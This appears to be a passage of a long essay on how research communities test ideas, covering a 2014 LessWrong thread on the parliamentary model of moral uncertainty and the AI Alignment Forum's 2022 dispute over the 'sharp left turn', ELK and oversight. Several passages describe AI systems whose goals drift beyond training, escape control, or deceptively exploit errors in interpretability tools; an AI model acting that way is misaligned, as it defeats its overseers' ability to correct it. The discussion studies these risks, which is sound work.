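Wikipedia's editors summarise knowledge that other people have produced. They can avoid deciding whether a claim is true because they rely on publishers, journals and newspapers to have checked it. Researchers with a new claim have no such source to cite, and much of their job is drawing new conclusions from published work, which Wikipedia's editors must not do. The verifiability policy also rules out most blogs and forum posts as sources, except those by established experts. Christensen's blog could publish Integral's reviews, but a Wikipedia editor could not have used them as evidence about monetary policy.

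Research can still have procedures despite this difference. Academic journals use peer review, in which specialists examine a paper before publication and can recommend it without believing its conclusion. Wikiversity, a sister project of Wikipedia for learning and research, allows original work. Its page *Original research* requires contributors who make a discovery by combining published ideas to submit it to peer review, and describes creating a system for handling research on a wiki as a major challenge for the community.

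Such a procedure would have to check much more than sources. For a conceptual argument, reviewers would need to establish what question it answers, whether its terms keep the same meaning throughout, whether its conclusion follows from its premises and whether somebody has made it before. They could also borrow a useful check from the early neutrality policy, under which editors should describe opposing views in a way their supporters can more or less accept. For example, critics of market monetarism would have to recognise their position in a market monetarist's account of it before reviewers considered the reply to it.

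The author should also say what would count against the claim. A market monetarist might say that a deep recession would count if it happened while the central bank kept nominal GDP on its path and no war or failed harvest explained it. Readers could then look for such a case, and the author would find it harder to explain away.

People who disagree about the Fed could probably agree on all these checks. But two arguments with opposite conclusions might both pass, because reviewers can find the reasoning sound and still disagree about the premises. Wikipedia's editors can describe both arguments in one article, but researchers with limited time have to choose which one to build on. To choose, they need evidence that both sides accept or a judge whose decision they will follow, as in a prize contest for alignment proposals.

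## LessWrong's trial of the Polymath method on moral uncertainty

In 2014 some users of LessWrong, a public forum about reasoning, philosophy and AI, used Polymath's rules to try to make progress on moral uncertainty, the problem of how to act when you don't know which moral theory is right. No experiment can settle the question, there was no judge to rule on it, and philosophers disagree about what a good answer would have to achieve. The attempt was small, but it is a fairly direct trial of Polymath's method outside mathematics.

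### The hope, and the doubts about it

Luke Muehlhauser of the Singularity Institute, which worked on the risks of advanced AI, had already presented Polymath1 to LessWrong's readers as an example. In *Hack Away at the Edges* (2011), he quoted Nielsen's account of the project and argued that intellectual breakthroughs usually come from dozens of people who build on each other's ideas and take many wrong turns. He applied this to Friendly AI, an early name for much of what people now call alignment. He expected any solution to come from dozens or hundreds of people working at the tractable edges of its subproblems, not from a few clever people thinking hard in silence.

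One commenter who had taken part in Polymath1 thought it a poor example. They wrote that the fame of Gowers and Tao had mostly sustained the project, and that Dyer, the high-school teacher, was a cherry-picked contributor. Asked whether the two men's mathematical talent had been critical, the commenter answered yes. Another user suggested that their prestige had mainly helped people settle on a place to gather, just as traders go to a particular stock exchange because other traders are there. The commenter accepted this but said that both men had also done a good deal of the mathematics.

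Another commenter worried that if an organisation pays people to work at the edges of a problem that is too hard, they may produce "cargo-cult work", which looks like research but leads nowhere, until it fills the whole field. Muehlhauser's advice depends on people telling real edges from imaginary ones, which requires a test of what counts as a contribution. One optimist gave even odds that somebody would make "valuable progress" on Friendly AI if the smartest half of every LessWrong meetup worked persistently on the most promising open problem they could find. The optimist did not say who would decide what was valuable.

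### A parliament of moral theories

Daniel Dewey organised the trial with a post called *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty* (2014). He had discussed the idea with two other users, ESRogs and Stefan Schubert, at a meeting of effective altruists, people who try to find the most effective ways to do good. They chose to work on the Parliamentary Model, which was developed by the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord.

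Suppose you think it 90 per cent likely that you should look after only yourself (egoism) and 10 per cent likely that you should maximise everyone's well-being (total utilitarianism). You then imagine a parliament with 90 egoist delegates and 10 utilitarian ones. They bargain and vote, and you do what they decide. The utilitarians can give way on most issues in exchange for support on the few they care about most. In Bostrom's example, you might live selfishly but give part of your income to research on risks to human survival.

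A party with 90 delegates could win every vote, so Bostrom and Ord added a trick. The option with the most votes always wins, but the delegates believe that each vote is a lottery, in which an option with 10 per cent of the votes has a 10 per cent chance of winning. The majority therefore thinks it could lose, which gives it a reason to bargain.

Bostrom admitted that the parliamentary model was far from a complete formal model, and Dewey called it under-specified. Bostrom and Ord had not chosen a rule for setting the agenda. They wanted to forbid blackmail and similar tactics but had not fully worked out which ones. Every voting system has known defects, and they had not said which to accept. Two people with identical moral views could therefore use the model and get different instructions.

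Dewey asked readers to clarify and formalise the model and compare it with its rivals. He stressed two of Polymath's rules, that participants should announce long private work and limit each comment to one new insight. He also encouraged participants to have fun and read each other charitably, and he set up a separate thread for remarks about the project itself. The only person who replied there said that LessWrong had the right kind of community for the project.

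He suggested three questions:

- What properties should the model have? One candidate was Pareto efficiency, which means that no other option would be better for one theory without being worse for another.
- How exactly should the delegates negotiate?
- Are there other models that a good version of the parliament would provably beat?

The first question asked participants to write part of their own success criteria, which Gowers had not needed to ask of his readers.

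### When one theory has much more at stake

The thread opens with a difficult case in which you have only one decision to make, between A and B. One theory considers A slightly better, the other considers it vastly worse, and you find the first theory slightly more probable. For illustration, suppose you have 51 per cent credence in the theory that prefers A by 1 point and 49 per cent in the theory that prefers B by 1,000. The parliament chooses A by 51 votes to 49. The losing delegates would give up almost anything to change the result, but they have nothing to trade because there are no other decisions.

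The commenter who raised the case saw three possible responses. The first was to exclude single decisions, but people do make important ones, for instance on their deathbeds. The second was to accept A, which seemed terrible. The third, which the commenter preferred, was for the parliament to take into account how strongly the delegates felt.

That is difficult because 1,000 points on one theory's scale may not mean the same as 1,000 on another's. A second commenter pointed out that putting every theory on one scale looks like a kind of utilitarianism about theories, and showed that delegates can compromise without a common scale. Suppose the first theory ranks B highest and A lowest, while the second ranks A highest and B lowest. A third option, C, is 90 per cent as good as B under the first theory but only 40 per cent as good as A under the second. Choosing C with a probability of two thirds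 and A with a probability of one third gives each theory 60 per cent of the value of its top option.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, an Oxford researcher who posted as owencb, had written a paper with Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill about similar procedures. They had proved that such procedures can go round in circles if the bargaining starts only once the options are known. He thought much the same argument applied to the parliament and sketched it with three equally probable theories:

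| Choice | Theory 1 ranks A, B, C | Theory 2 ranks B, C, A | Theory 3 ranks C, A, B | Parliament |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | A | B | A | A |
| B or C | B | B | C | B |
| C or A | A | C | C | C |

The parliament prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, so whichever option you choose, it prefers another. Cotton-Barratt concluded that the delegates should negotiate before they know which decisions they will face. Delegates who expect a few decisions to matter enormously under their theory could then give up influence over the others in exchange for more influence over those few.

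### Bargaining without a starting point

One commenter thought that bargaining was central to the model and suggested replacing the votes with the Nash bargaining solution, a standard tool in economics. The disagreement point is what each side gets if they fail to make a deal. For each possible deal, you multiply together the sides' gains over that point, then choose the deal with the largest product.

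For example, suppose two theories each get 0 without a deal. One deal would give them 8 and 2, and another would give them 5 and 5. The products are 16 and 25, so the second deal wins. Doubling all of one theory's numbers would double both products and leave the winner unchanged, so there is no need to compare one theory's points with another's. But if the first theory got 6 without a deal, the equal split would be ruled out because it would give that theory less.

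Real negotiators usually know what will happen if the talks fail. Moral theories never actually negotiate, so somebody has to make up an answer. The commenters had three suggestions:

- a lottery in which each theory gets its own way with a probability equal to your credence in it;
- the worst outcome for each theory;
- the conduct of an ordinary decent person, who is kind to their family, cheats a little on their taxes and doesn't murder anyone.

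A supporter of the lottery saw no way to justify anything else, since the original model already specified what would happen if the delegates did not trade. The other side replied that the parliament might start from scratch, with more probable theories having more bargaining power.

To compare these approaches, the commenter who had proposed Nash bargaining worked out an example with credences of 90 and 10 per cent in two theories. With the lottery as the starting point, the more probable theory scored about 0.95 out of a possible 1 and the less probable one about 0.28. With zero as the starting point and nine delegates against one, the commenter calculated scores of 0.98 and 0.16, but the correct figures are about 0.95 and 0.32. The commenter concluded that the lottery tended to favour the less probable theory, when in this example that theory does slightly better without it. Nobody in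 the thread noticed the error, although several participants could have checked the calculation in a few minutes.

Another exchange went much better. Some participants suspected that all this bargaining was an elaborate way of putting each theory's scores on a fair scale, weighting them by credence and adding them up. Cotton-Barratt tested this with two theories that disagree about two choices, A or B and C or D, either of which might come up:

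1. The first theory prefers A and C, and cares twice as much about getting A as about getting C.
2. The second theory prefers B and D, and cares twice as much about getting D as about getting B.
3. You have two-thirds credence in the first theory. Adding up then gives C a score of ⅔ × 1 and D a score of ⅓ × 2, which is a tie.
4. If the theories bargain from the lottery, they settle on always choosing A, but choosing D over C three times out of four.

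Bargaining therefore favours D, while adding up is exactly neutral. Cotton-Barratt left one step unproved, but it holds. Someone replied with a refinement: by a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi, the final bargain can always be described as adding up on some scale, but the scale has to change with the theories and credences. Another participant, who had shared the original suspicion, agreed and admitted having been confused by the counterexample for a while. Within a few comments, the participants turned a guess into a more accurate claim that they all seemed to accept, much as people do on MathOverflow.

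They could do this because Cotton-Barratt had stipulated everything in advance, including the bargaining rule and the disagreement point. Anyone could then check the calculation, whatever they thought about morality or his assumptions.

### Proposals for criteria

The participants never agreed on a list of requirements for a good model. The commenter who introduced Nash bargaining began with a short list that mostly describes the original model: theories should have delegates with preferences, the delegates should be able to defend vital interests by conceding others, and they should not use dirty tricks. Nobody objected to the list or used it to rule anything out.

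Another participant brought up Arrow's theorem, a famous result about voting. With three or more options, no method of combining rankings can meet all of these conditions:

- If everyone prefers X to Y, so does the group.
- The group's choice between X and Y depends only on how people rank those two.
- No single voter always gets their way.

One participant advised the others to decide immediately which condition to give up. Another replied that the problem would disappear if the group could be indifferent between options. This was wrong because the theorem already allows ties, but the next commenter objected only that the group would still have to choose something. Somebody else wanted to drop the second condition. The group came closest to adopting a criterion when, after a short discussion, at least two people agreed to keep a weaker version of that condition, under which adding a near-copy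 of an option should not change the outcome.

ESRogs tried to settle the problem statement instead. He described a parliament of 100 members who vote on 10 bills in a known order and know how much each bill is worth to every other member. If no one objected, he wanted to move on to bargaining strategies. Others were friendly and suggested starting with two members and two bills, holding the votes simultaneously, or picking one bill at random. Someone pointed out that the value of one bill can depend on another. For example, a member who eats beef but not people will change their mind about a ban on eating people if the parliament first declares that cows are people. ESRogs thought it might be interesting to analyse both versions, but he never got to the bargaining strategies.

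The most ambitious plan was to write several precise descriptions of the problem, choose the one that best fitted people's intuitions, and look for a method that provably solved it, but nobody wrote the descriptions. The commenter who proposed the plan also saw that if the group could write down a score for good solutions, that would amount to solving the problem.

Participants also had different uses for the model in mind. Dewey presented it as a guide for a morally uncertain person. Someone who had discussed it at two workshops in Boston was thinking of an AI system that builds its own successor. A majority of the values in such a system could vote to leave the minority out of the next version, and the workshops had failed to find a voting rule that reliably prevented this. A person choosing a charity does not have that problem, so a solution good enough for one purpose might be useless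 for the other. The participants did not decide which purpose they were working on.

In all, at least a dozen people wrote about 70 comments, some of them on 29 and 30 September 2014. Polymath1's participants took about three days to write that many. LessWrong's trial ended without a summary or a preferred version of the model.

### The papers that came later

People continued to mention moral parliaments without working out the details. In *Does any thorough discussion of moral parliaments exist?*, richard_ngo (2019) wrote that he was surprised to find no papers on the idea. The most cited link was still a blog post from 2009. He had also found Dewey's thread and slides by the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves, titled *The Parliamentary Model of Moral Uncertainty*. In them, Greaves used Nash bargaining to make the model precise.

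The corresponding paper, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (2019), had appeared the month before. It set the voting aside and used a version of the Nash solution in which more probable theories have more bargaining power. The main alternative to this bargaining approach is maximising expected choiceworthiness, which means scoring each option by each theory, weighting the scores by your credence in each theory and adding them up. This requires the theories' scores to be on a common scale.

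Bargaining was good at finding compromises. If two options are each perfect according to one theory and worthless according to the other, and a third achieves 70 per cent of the maximum value on both, the Nash solution is the third option for any credences between 30 and 70 per cent. But the solution also depends on how you divide up your decisions. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine Jenny, who has equal credence in two theories and must make two choices. She can kill one person or let two die, and she can give a million dollars to homeless people or to preventing human extinction. The first theory gives most weight to preventing extinction, and the second to not killing. If she takes the choices separately, the Nash solution is to flip a coin for each. If she takes them together, it is to let the two people die and give the money to preventing extinction, which is close to the best outcome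 on both theories.

This difficulty also arose at the start of LessWrong's thread, where a theory with a lot at stake had nothing to trade. The obvious remedy is to consider all your decisions together, but nobody can plan a whole life at once. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also found that if bargaining recommends splitting a donor's budget between two causes, it ranks tossing a suitably weighted coin and giving everything to one cause as equally good. They doubted that people who like to split their donations would accept that. They tentatively judged bargaining inferior to at least one version of its rival, though they did not think the matter was clear-cut.

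Two years later, Newberry and Ord (2021) brought back voting in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*. They dated the parliamentary idea to Bostrom in 2006 and recommended proportional chances voting, in which an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. As in the original model, the delegates believe a lottery will decide the outcome, but the option with the most votes actually wins.

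Newberry and Ord illustrate the parliamentary approach with Kira, who is ordering dinner. She has 40 per cent credence that only human welfare matters, 30 per cent that pigs also count but clams don't, 10 per cent that all animals count, and 20 per cent that eating pork is forbidden. Her most probable theory recommends the pork pie. The linguine with clams is the option most likely to be permissible, at 50 per cent. Newberry and Ord think her parliament would probably settle on lentil curry, because no delegate strongly objects to it. They concede that the example lacks the detail for a formal verdict, so the answer depends partly on a guess about how the delegates would bargain.

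### Whether the papers drew on the thread

The paper on bargaining shares several ideas with the thread. It considers three main kinds of disagreement point: a lottery between the theories' favourite options, the worst outcome for each theory, and something fixed from outside, such as doing nothing. Commenters had suggested a version of each in 2014. They had also proposed giving more probable theories more power through larger exponents in the Nash product, as the paper does.

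Cotton-Barratt both took part in the thread and co-wrote the paper. The paper's opening footnote credits him with the idea of applying Nash bargaining to moral uncertainty and does not mention LessWrong. In the thread, he used Nash bargaining "as suggested in another comment thread", apparently by someone else. He may have had the idea independently or earlier, and anyone who applies Nash bargaining to this problem will soon need a disagreement point. The discussion seems likely to have helped, but the overlap does not prove it. The paper also says that, to its authors' knowledge, nobody had yet explored this application of bargaining theory. That is fair if it refers to academic work, but the commenters had already begun to explore it.

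The evidence for Newberry and Ord is weaker. They use the same cycle of three theories, but it is a version of the Condorcet paradox, which is well known in voting theory. Ord had also worked on similar cycles with Cotton-Barratt before Dewey's post. They thank Cotton-Barratt for a different point, about why the rival approach struggles to find compromises.

One of the thread's best points was an objection to the imaginary lottery, which Dewey had reposted from an older comment by a reader called Harras. For illustration, suppose eight theories, each with 11 per cent credence, have different favourite options but agree that X would be terrible. A ninth theory, with 12 per cent, prefers X. Because the delegates believe a lottery will decide the outcome, the first eight groups see little reason to unite behind one option. X wins with 12 per cent of the votes, although you are 88 per cent sure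 that it is terrible. Newberry and Ord's proposal appears open to the same problem, but their section on objections does not discuss it, though they may not have read the thread.

### Why the trial stopped

The lack of agreed criteria probably held the participants back. ESRogs waited for agreement on a set-up, but people suggested more alternatives instead. Cotton-Barratt made progress by choosing his own assumptions and working out what followed, and he and Greaves did the same at greater length in their paper. Philosophers still had no agreed list of requirements in 2021, when Newberry and Ord named the search for common criteria as a task for the future. That was essentially Dewey's first question, and both pairs wrote useful papers without an agreed answer to it.

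The thread also lacked a host who did what Gowers and Tao had done. Nobody summarised the discussion or told the others which suggestion to pursue next. A host could have picked ESRogs's parliament or the Nash solution for everyone to work on for a week, without claiming that it was the right model.

The calculation probably went uncorrected because readers lacked time or attention. A missing standard cannot explain it, since everyone accepts the rules of arithmetic. Polymath1's participants were spending weeks on the proof, so mistakes mattered to them, but someone who visited this thread for an evening had little reason to check the figures.

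Participants also had little to gain by staying. Gowers's readers could expect a joint paper, while Dewey offered an interesting problem and good company. In a footnote, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt specify who had the original idea and who led the rest of the work. Such credit is useful to an academic but hard to assign across 70 comments.

A single short trial cannot show which of these explanations is right. Polymath12 also lost momentum, even though it had a precise conjecture and no one disputed what would prove it, so a thread's fading is weak evidence that its participants lacked criteria. Dewey could have learned more by starting a second thread with the Nash solution and the lottery fixed from the beginning. If the same people had then worked on it for a month, without a better host or more reward, the lack of criteria would have been the likely reason the first thread faded.

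## The AI Alignment Forum and the dispute over what the problem is

The thread on moral parliaments drew about 70 comments and then stopped. In 2018 the team behind LessWrong opened the AI Alignment Forum, a separate site for alignment research, and that experiment has lasted much longer. By August 2021, according to the site's *Welcome & FAQ!* (2021), several hundred researchers had contributed about 2,000 posts and 9,000 comments. Many of them worked on alignment full time. A year later, some of the best-known researchers among them were still arguing about what the alignment problem was.

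### Who may post, and who decides

The forum replaced a smaller site built by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the later name of the Singularity Institute, where Muehlhauser worked. That site was for one approach to alignment, agent foundations, which is the largely mathematical study of how an ideal reasoner would think and choose. It dates from around 2015, according to the EA Forum's reference page *AI Alignment Forum*. Raymond Arnold of the LessWrong team announced a trial version of its replacement in July 2018. He wrote in *Announcing AlignmentForum.org Beta* that agent foundations was only one paradigm and that researchers in different paradigms needed to be in contact. The full site opened that October. In *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum*, Habryka (2018) named helping newcomers start technical research as one of its core goals.

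Only members can post directly to the forum, and there were between 50 and 100 of them in both 2018 and 2021. Everything they post also appears on LessWrong, where anyone can comment. A student with no connections in the field who finds a mistake in a post can point it out on LessWrong, and a member who likes her comment can promote it to the forum. She can then answer members who reply to it on the forum. Readers vote on posts and comments, as on MathOverflow, but the forum keeps its scores separate from LessWrong's so that they more closely reflect the opinions of alignment researchers.

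Since August 2021, outsiders have also been able to submit work to the forum itself. They get a decision within three days, and rejections include at least one sentence of explanation. Membership is much harder to get. Even someone who works on alignment professionally and does it very well doesn't qualify unless several existing members are excited to see their work.

The forum's founders wrote that two decades earlier they might have started a journal or conference, but that a website could offer faster and more thorough peer review. They did not present Polymath or MathOverflow as a model. They also hoped discussion on the site would help the field form good standards and methods. Gowers's readers already had such standards when they joined Polymath1, so the forum is a better test of whether people can develop success criteria by arguing in public.

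The forum is not an entirely open test, however, because its founders chose the participants. They did so to fix what they saw as a problem with existing sites, where nobody knew what readers could take for granted. A stranger with a conceptual argument therefore has to impress people whose judgement is already trusted there, which a stranger with a correct proof would not have to do on a mathematics blog. The administrators accept that they will miss some good work this way. On the day of Arnold's announcement, one LessWrong user objected to the "explicit status stratification" and asked the team to at least hide it. Another commenter later worried about telling researchers elsewhere that they could join a forum on AI safety only by first posting on a site about rationality.

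Before the launch, the team asked 34 invited users to rate how often they wanted to see various kinds of post, on a scale from 1 to 5. New theoretical work scored 4.4 and new machine learning work 4.2. Discussion of research methods, background assumptions and what progress would require scored 4.1, so these users wanted such discussion almost as often as new research.

Newcomers face the same uncertainty. In 2021 the forum recommended four introductory series by different researchers, chosen to cover several paradigms. One reader took the list's order literally and started with *Embedded Agency*, which presents MIRI's approach, but found it a confusing introduction and only came to appreciate it later. Another commenter pointed out that the list omitted interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained network, though it had become a large part of the field.

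### A smiling face labelled "SAD"

In 2022 Nate Soares of MIRI judged whether each of more than a dozen research plans addressed what he considered the hardest part of alignment. He had already described that part in *A central AI alignment problem*, where he wrote that working out how to aim a very capable AI system at anything is harder than deciding where to aim it.

Soares expects a "sharp left turn", when a system's abilities suddenly extend far beyond its training but the good behaviour its developers trained into it does not. He compares this to human evolution, in which the sex drive very effectively led people to have children until they became intelligent enough to invent contraception.

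To separate this problem from disputes about morality, Soares imagines an AI system whose only task is to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamonds. The goal is easy to describe, and the system need not let anyone correct it. Even if developers trained it to make diamonds in many settings, he thinks it would still pursue something else after the sharp left turn, and that researchers have basically no idea how to prevent this.

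One of the plans he judged came from Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman, who had published a small experiment with image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into categories. The pictures show faces with words written on them. In the labelled examples, smiling faces always carry a happy word and sad faces a sad one, so a program that gets every example right may have learned to classify by expression or by word. It then receives unlabelled pictures in which the two disagree, such as a smiling face with "SAD" written across it. Armstrong and Gorman want the program to detect that both rules fit the labelled examples and to keep both as candidates for what its makers meant.

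Armstrong sees this as a miniature version of the alignment problem. An AI system learns a simple substitute for what people want, which works until the system understands more or its surroundings change. He wants the system's goal to change along with its understanding. Gorman added that nobody knows when or where superintelligence will arise, so researchers need a version of the problem small enough to start on now.

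Soares thought that having a system ask people about ambiguous cases was a fine, simple tool, but that it would help only once somebody knew how to make a vastly more capable system pursue any chosen concept. He could not see how the experiment helped with that. Rob Bensinger, who had criticised the plan on Twitter, compared the two tasks to building a safe bridge and building a safe elevator.

None of them disputed what the program did with the pictures. They could have agreed on how to score it and still disagreed about whether a high score was progress on alignment. Gowers and Tao were also unsure at first whether Dyer's coin puzzle would help them, but they found out within weeks, when the proof was finished.

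The exchange also shows how much effort it takes to find out what another researcher is trying to do. Soares could not work out Armstrong's views from his published writing, so he showed Armstrong a draft, and Armstrong and Gorman asked Soares to use their own words. Armstrong still had to explain afterwards that asking people for labels was a minor part of the method, and one he had repeatedly tried to play down.

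Soares presented most of the other plans through imaginary conversations with the people who proposed them. He admitted that he had not shown them most of these conversations, because checking would have delayed the post too much. One reader said they would be embarrassed to publish criticism of invented paraphrases. John Wentworth, another researcher on the list, replied that the work Soares had described had come up once in conversation and was not what he spent most of his time on.

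### Why the replies did not settle it

Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) wrote the longest reply. ARC was working on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows, and had held a prize contest for solutions. The basic idea is to train a "reporter" alongside the system and update the reporter as training gradually changes the system.

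Soares objected that the system might gain its most important abilities outside this gradual training, much as people gained most of theirs from culture rather than genes. He also objected that its concepts might change until the reporter could no longer follow them.

Christiano answered the first by listing ways in which it could happen:

- The system might search internally for plans that work.
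- Some patterns of thought might spread inside it at the expense of others, as in natural selection.
- It might reason about how to think better.
- It might invent new algorithms with alignment problems of their own.

He thought some of these were real difficulties but saw no reason why any of them had to defeat ARC's approach. He thought the second objection amounted to saying that ELK might be impossible. He wanted Soares to describe a particular computation that an AI system could be running and on which a reporter would fail. He added that he had been around MIRI for a long time and probably understood its position better than almost anyone outside it, but still found the argument too vague to use. He granted that Soares might reasonably feel the same about ARC's hopes.

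Christiano and Soares knew each other's work and shared a technical vocabulary, but they had no agreed way to tell whether an objection was specific enough to count. On MathOverflow, somebody would normally have asked for a counterexample. Christiano did ask for one, but Soares's point was that the trouble would come from abilities nobody had seen yet.

Rohin Shah, whose views Soares had also presented in an imaginary conversation, was more direct. He agreed that his plans did not engage much with the sharp left turn, but he thought such a turn was unlikely and that he was right to prepare for the cases he expected. He summarized his plan in one sentence as giving the people overseeing a system as much power as possible to detect problems in its results and reasoning. Soares and Shah therefore agreed about what Shah's work would do, but not about whether it would need to do more.

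The table sets out what these researchers were trying to solve in 2022.

| Researcher | Statement of the problem | What would count as progress |
|---|---|---|
| Soares | Keeping a system aimed at a chosen goal after its abilities outgrow its training | Work that would help with this if it achieved its own aims |
| Christiano | The hardest difficulties that people can describe through concrete examples | An algorithm that handles every failure anyone can describe |
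| Wentworth | Obstacles that recur in many different plans, such as how a mind represents concepts | Theorems about these representations that also hold up in existing systems |
| Shah | Bad results or bad reasoning that overseers fail to notice | Stronger oversight during training |
| Armstrong | Goals that stop matching people's wishes when a system's picture of the world changes | Experiments in which the goal changes with the picture |

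Soares gave credit to some work that he expected to fail. Wentworth was investigating whether the world determines which concepts are useful, in which case even a very alien mind might share many of ours. Soares doubted this, but he counted the work as an attempt on the real problem because the work would solve a large part of that problem if the idea were true. By his count, roughly three approaches supported by MIRI addressed part of the problem, and one or two others might help if they succeeded beyond his expectations. At least nine, including ELK and Shah's plan, assumed the problem away or tried to avoid it.

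Other commenters traced the dispute to a more specific assumption. One suggested that the two sides picture training differently. If training works like evolution, a system could learn and plan for a very long time between corrections and become quite different in the meantime. If it works like learning within a single lifetime, the system keeps receiving corrections as it learns, so there would be many small turns instead of a single sharp one, though any of them could still damage alignment.

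Contributors also disputed the comparison with evolution. Shah found it unconvincing because developers can at least try to instil the goals they want, whereas natural selection never tried to make people care about spreading their genes. Another commenter argued that evolution shaped how people's brains learn rather than selecting their goals directly, so the better comparison is with how a person acquires values while growing up. Someone else replied that this comparison is doubtful too, because a person's brain keeps much the same basic design throughout life. These arguments are useful, but they are about which of two analogies fits a machine that did not yet exist.

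An observation could in principle settle this dispute, which makes it more like the one about quantum gravity than the one about the drinking age. But Soares expected little further evidence before the turn itself. When people told him they would change their minds later if he proved right, he answered that his view did not predict the warning signs they were waiting for. On his account, a sceptic who waits for proof would get it too late to use. If he is wrong, he would not have to admit it by any particular date.

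### Whether to agree on the problem first

Wentworth thought that stating the problem accurately and precisely might itself be the hard part. He recommended comparing why different plans fail, noticing when similar obstacles recur, and trying to state what those obstacles have in common. Once researchers had a fair idea of the main obstacles, they could mostly ignore plans that didn't address them. He compared waiting for a formal version to refusing to say whether an updated vaccine works until a large clinical trial has finished.

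One commenter pointed out that researchers who follow this advice may spend years trying to state precisely an obstacle that does not exist. Wentworth replied that they would have plenty of chances to notice as they tried. That is true of a mathematician who keeps finding counterexamples, but it is less reassuring when the obstacle is a prediction about future machines. Trying to lay out the whole field at once raises a related difficulty. When a LessWrong user proposed weekly meetings to map all the open problems in alignment, a commenter warned that some plans start from incompatible designs. In one, an AI system takes good actions itself, and in another, it only finds arguments that lead people to take them.

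Richard Ngo, another researcher whose views Soares had presented, gave Soares's view a probability of perhaps 20 per cent and found many others plausible. He thought an idea nobody had considered yet might make the problem easier, and that researchers should get better at looking for such ideas, including ones that would work if Soares was right. On this view, an early agreement could do harm by committing everyone to a statement that most of them had good reason to doubt.

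Soares had some sympathy with this. He welcomed attempts to get round the problem he saw, and he wrote that a hundred fairly independent plans aimed at it, pursued by two hundred people in total, might put the odds in humanity's favour. He objected to the balance of effort, which he thought resembled that of a field full of contingency plans with nobody working on Plan A. His count of nine plans that miss the same difficulty also shows a weakness in the case for diversity, because plans that all depend on the same false assumption give much less protection than they seem to.

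Christiano favoured working on whatever researchers could make concrete. For ELK, he and his colleagues wrote down algorithms and then tried to construct examples in which the algorithms did the wrong thing. Wentworth objected that this assumed away the task of finding the right statement of the problem. Christiano replied that "concrete" did not have to mean "formal", and that an example of how a plan would fail was enough. He compared himself to a cryptographer who fixes a known way of intercepting messages while a sceptic complains that the real problem is that security is hard. He argued that people would learn about any deeper pattern from particular cases and should be able to show it in one. Wentworth basically accepted this, although elsewhere in the discussion he maintained that Christiano was ignoring useful evidence.

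Armstrong had reached a similar conclusion about experiments after many years of work. He thought philosophy, mathematics and modelling had gone as far as they could for the time being, and that practical tests would produce the next theoretical insights. Others have more faith in mathematics. A call for people interested in mathematical alignment listed at least six research programmes, including MIRI's agent foundations and Christiano's theoretical work, and noted that the people involved were scattered and often did not publish.

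Restating the problem this way lets researchers test contributions, since a stranger can check a theorem or run Armstrong's pictures through another program. It is unlikely to produce a single problem statement, because the six programmes have at least six. Somebody still has to judge whether a theorem captures the original worry, as with definitions in Lean. But this is a smaller question than the one Soares and Christiano were arguing about, and a collaborator can do sound work without answering it first.

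### Whether posts build on one another

The evidence on this is thin and consists mostly of individual discussions. The forum's totals from 2021 come to about four and a half comments per post, while Polymath1 drew hundreds on a single problem. The forum's figure leaves out comments that stayed on LessWrong, and one post can build on another without a comment under either. The comparison therefore shows only that people used the forum and Polymath1 differently, with the forum used more for separate essays than for long joint discussions.

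In July 2018, participants in a MIRI summer programme spent a day writing posts for the trial site. The organisers published all the posts together, partly to encourage the participants to comment on one another's work. One organiser reported that the participants commented less than the organisers had hoped. Readers complained that so many posts at once were hard to digest and that each would have received more attention if published on its own day.

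A later open thread for half-formed ideas worked better. Wei Dai, a regular contributor, wrote that many researchers seemed optimistic about interpretability without having thought it through. Another researcher answered that if AI develops gradually, ordinary engineering practice should reveal problems before they become catastrophic, and that tools for looking inside a network would help. After several replies, Wei Dai agreed that such tools might let people notice that something was wrong, but he had been objecting to the claim that they would solve alignment. The participants had split one vague question into two clearer ones, much as MathOverflow users do.

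In the same thread, one person's objection directly changed another's work. A researcher had argued that errors in inspecting a network would probably be harmless, since nothing was trying to exploit them. Wei Dai objected, then noticed that the researcher had published a post the next day that seemed to say the opposite. The researcher explained that, after thinking longer about the objection, they had realised a deceptive system might exploit exactly those errors.

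Soares's post drew 49 comments, several of them from the people he had criticised. Some readers learned from the replies. One wrote that a comment about the different sources of a system's abilities had taught them something important. Shah and Ngo pointed to other posts on the same dispute, so its participants were reading one another. But none of the main disputants adopted another's statement of the problem in the comments.

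A reader who assessed the post the following year praised it for engaging seriously with other people's research, which they thought was rare in the field. They also guessed that alignment had made very little progress in recent years, and worried about a class of experts who had to believe that their own work was good and feasible because their salaries and reputations depended on it. This is one person's opinion, but it shows why the lack of a contribution test matters even among people who get on well, since researchers have little reason to give up a line of work if nobody can show that it has failed.

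### Disagreement in 2025

Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, took their case to a wider public in 2025 with the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. One reader on LessWrong summarised part of the argument as the claim that no alignment plan works even on paper. Another had thought the title literally true but, after reading a critic, called it only "basically reasonable". Readers who accepted much of the book could still disagree about which plans it ruled out, because "current techniques" could mean only the plans that AI companies intended to follow or anything that people could do with existing methods.

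*ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025) asks why experts disagree so strongly about whether artificial superintelligence threatens humanity's survival. Nielsen thinks the fundamental danger is the power superintelligence would give people, including easier access to dangerous technologies, whether or not a system ever escapes control. He argues that much alignment work, though well meant, speeds up progress towards catastrophic capabilities.

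If somebody found a reliable way to make an AI system pursue whatever goal its user chooses, Soares would have an answer to the question he considers hardest. Nielsen could agree that the method works and still regard it as a step towards disaster if it helps people build weapons. Soares has a milder version of this worry about interpretability, which he supports. Part of him expects developers to use it to make systems more capable long before it is good enough to help with the problem he cares about.

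## The contest on eliciting latent knowledge

Soares and Christiano could not agree on how specific an objection had to be before it counted. Christiano and his colleagues at ARC had already tried to settle this for a narrower problem, eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). They wrote a long report that explained how to show that a proposed solution fails, and in early 2022 they paid strangers for ideas that avoided the failures ARC already knew about. An entrant could agree with Soares that ELK misses the hardest part of alignment and still know what ARC was asking for.

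### A diamond and a camera

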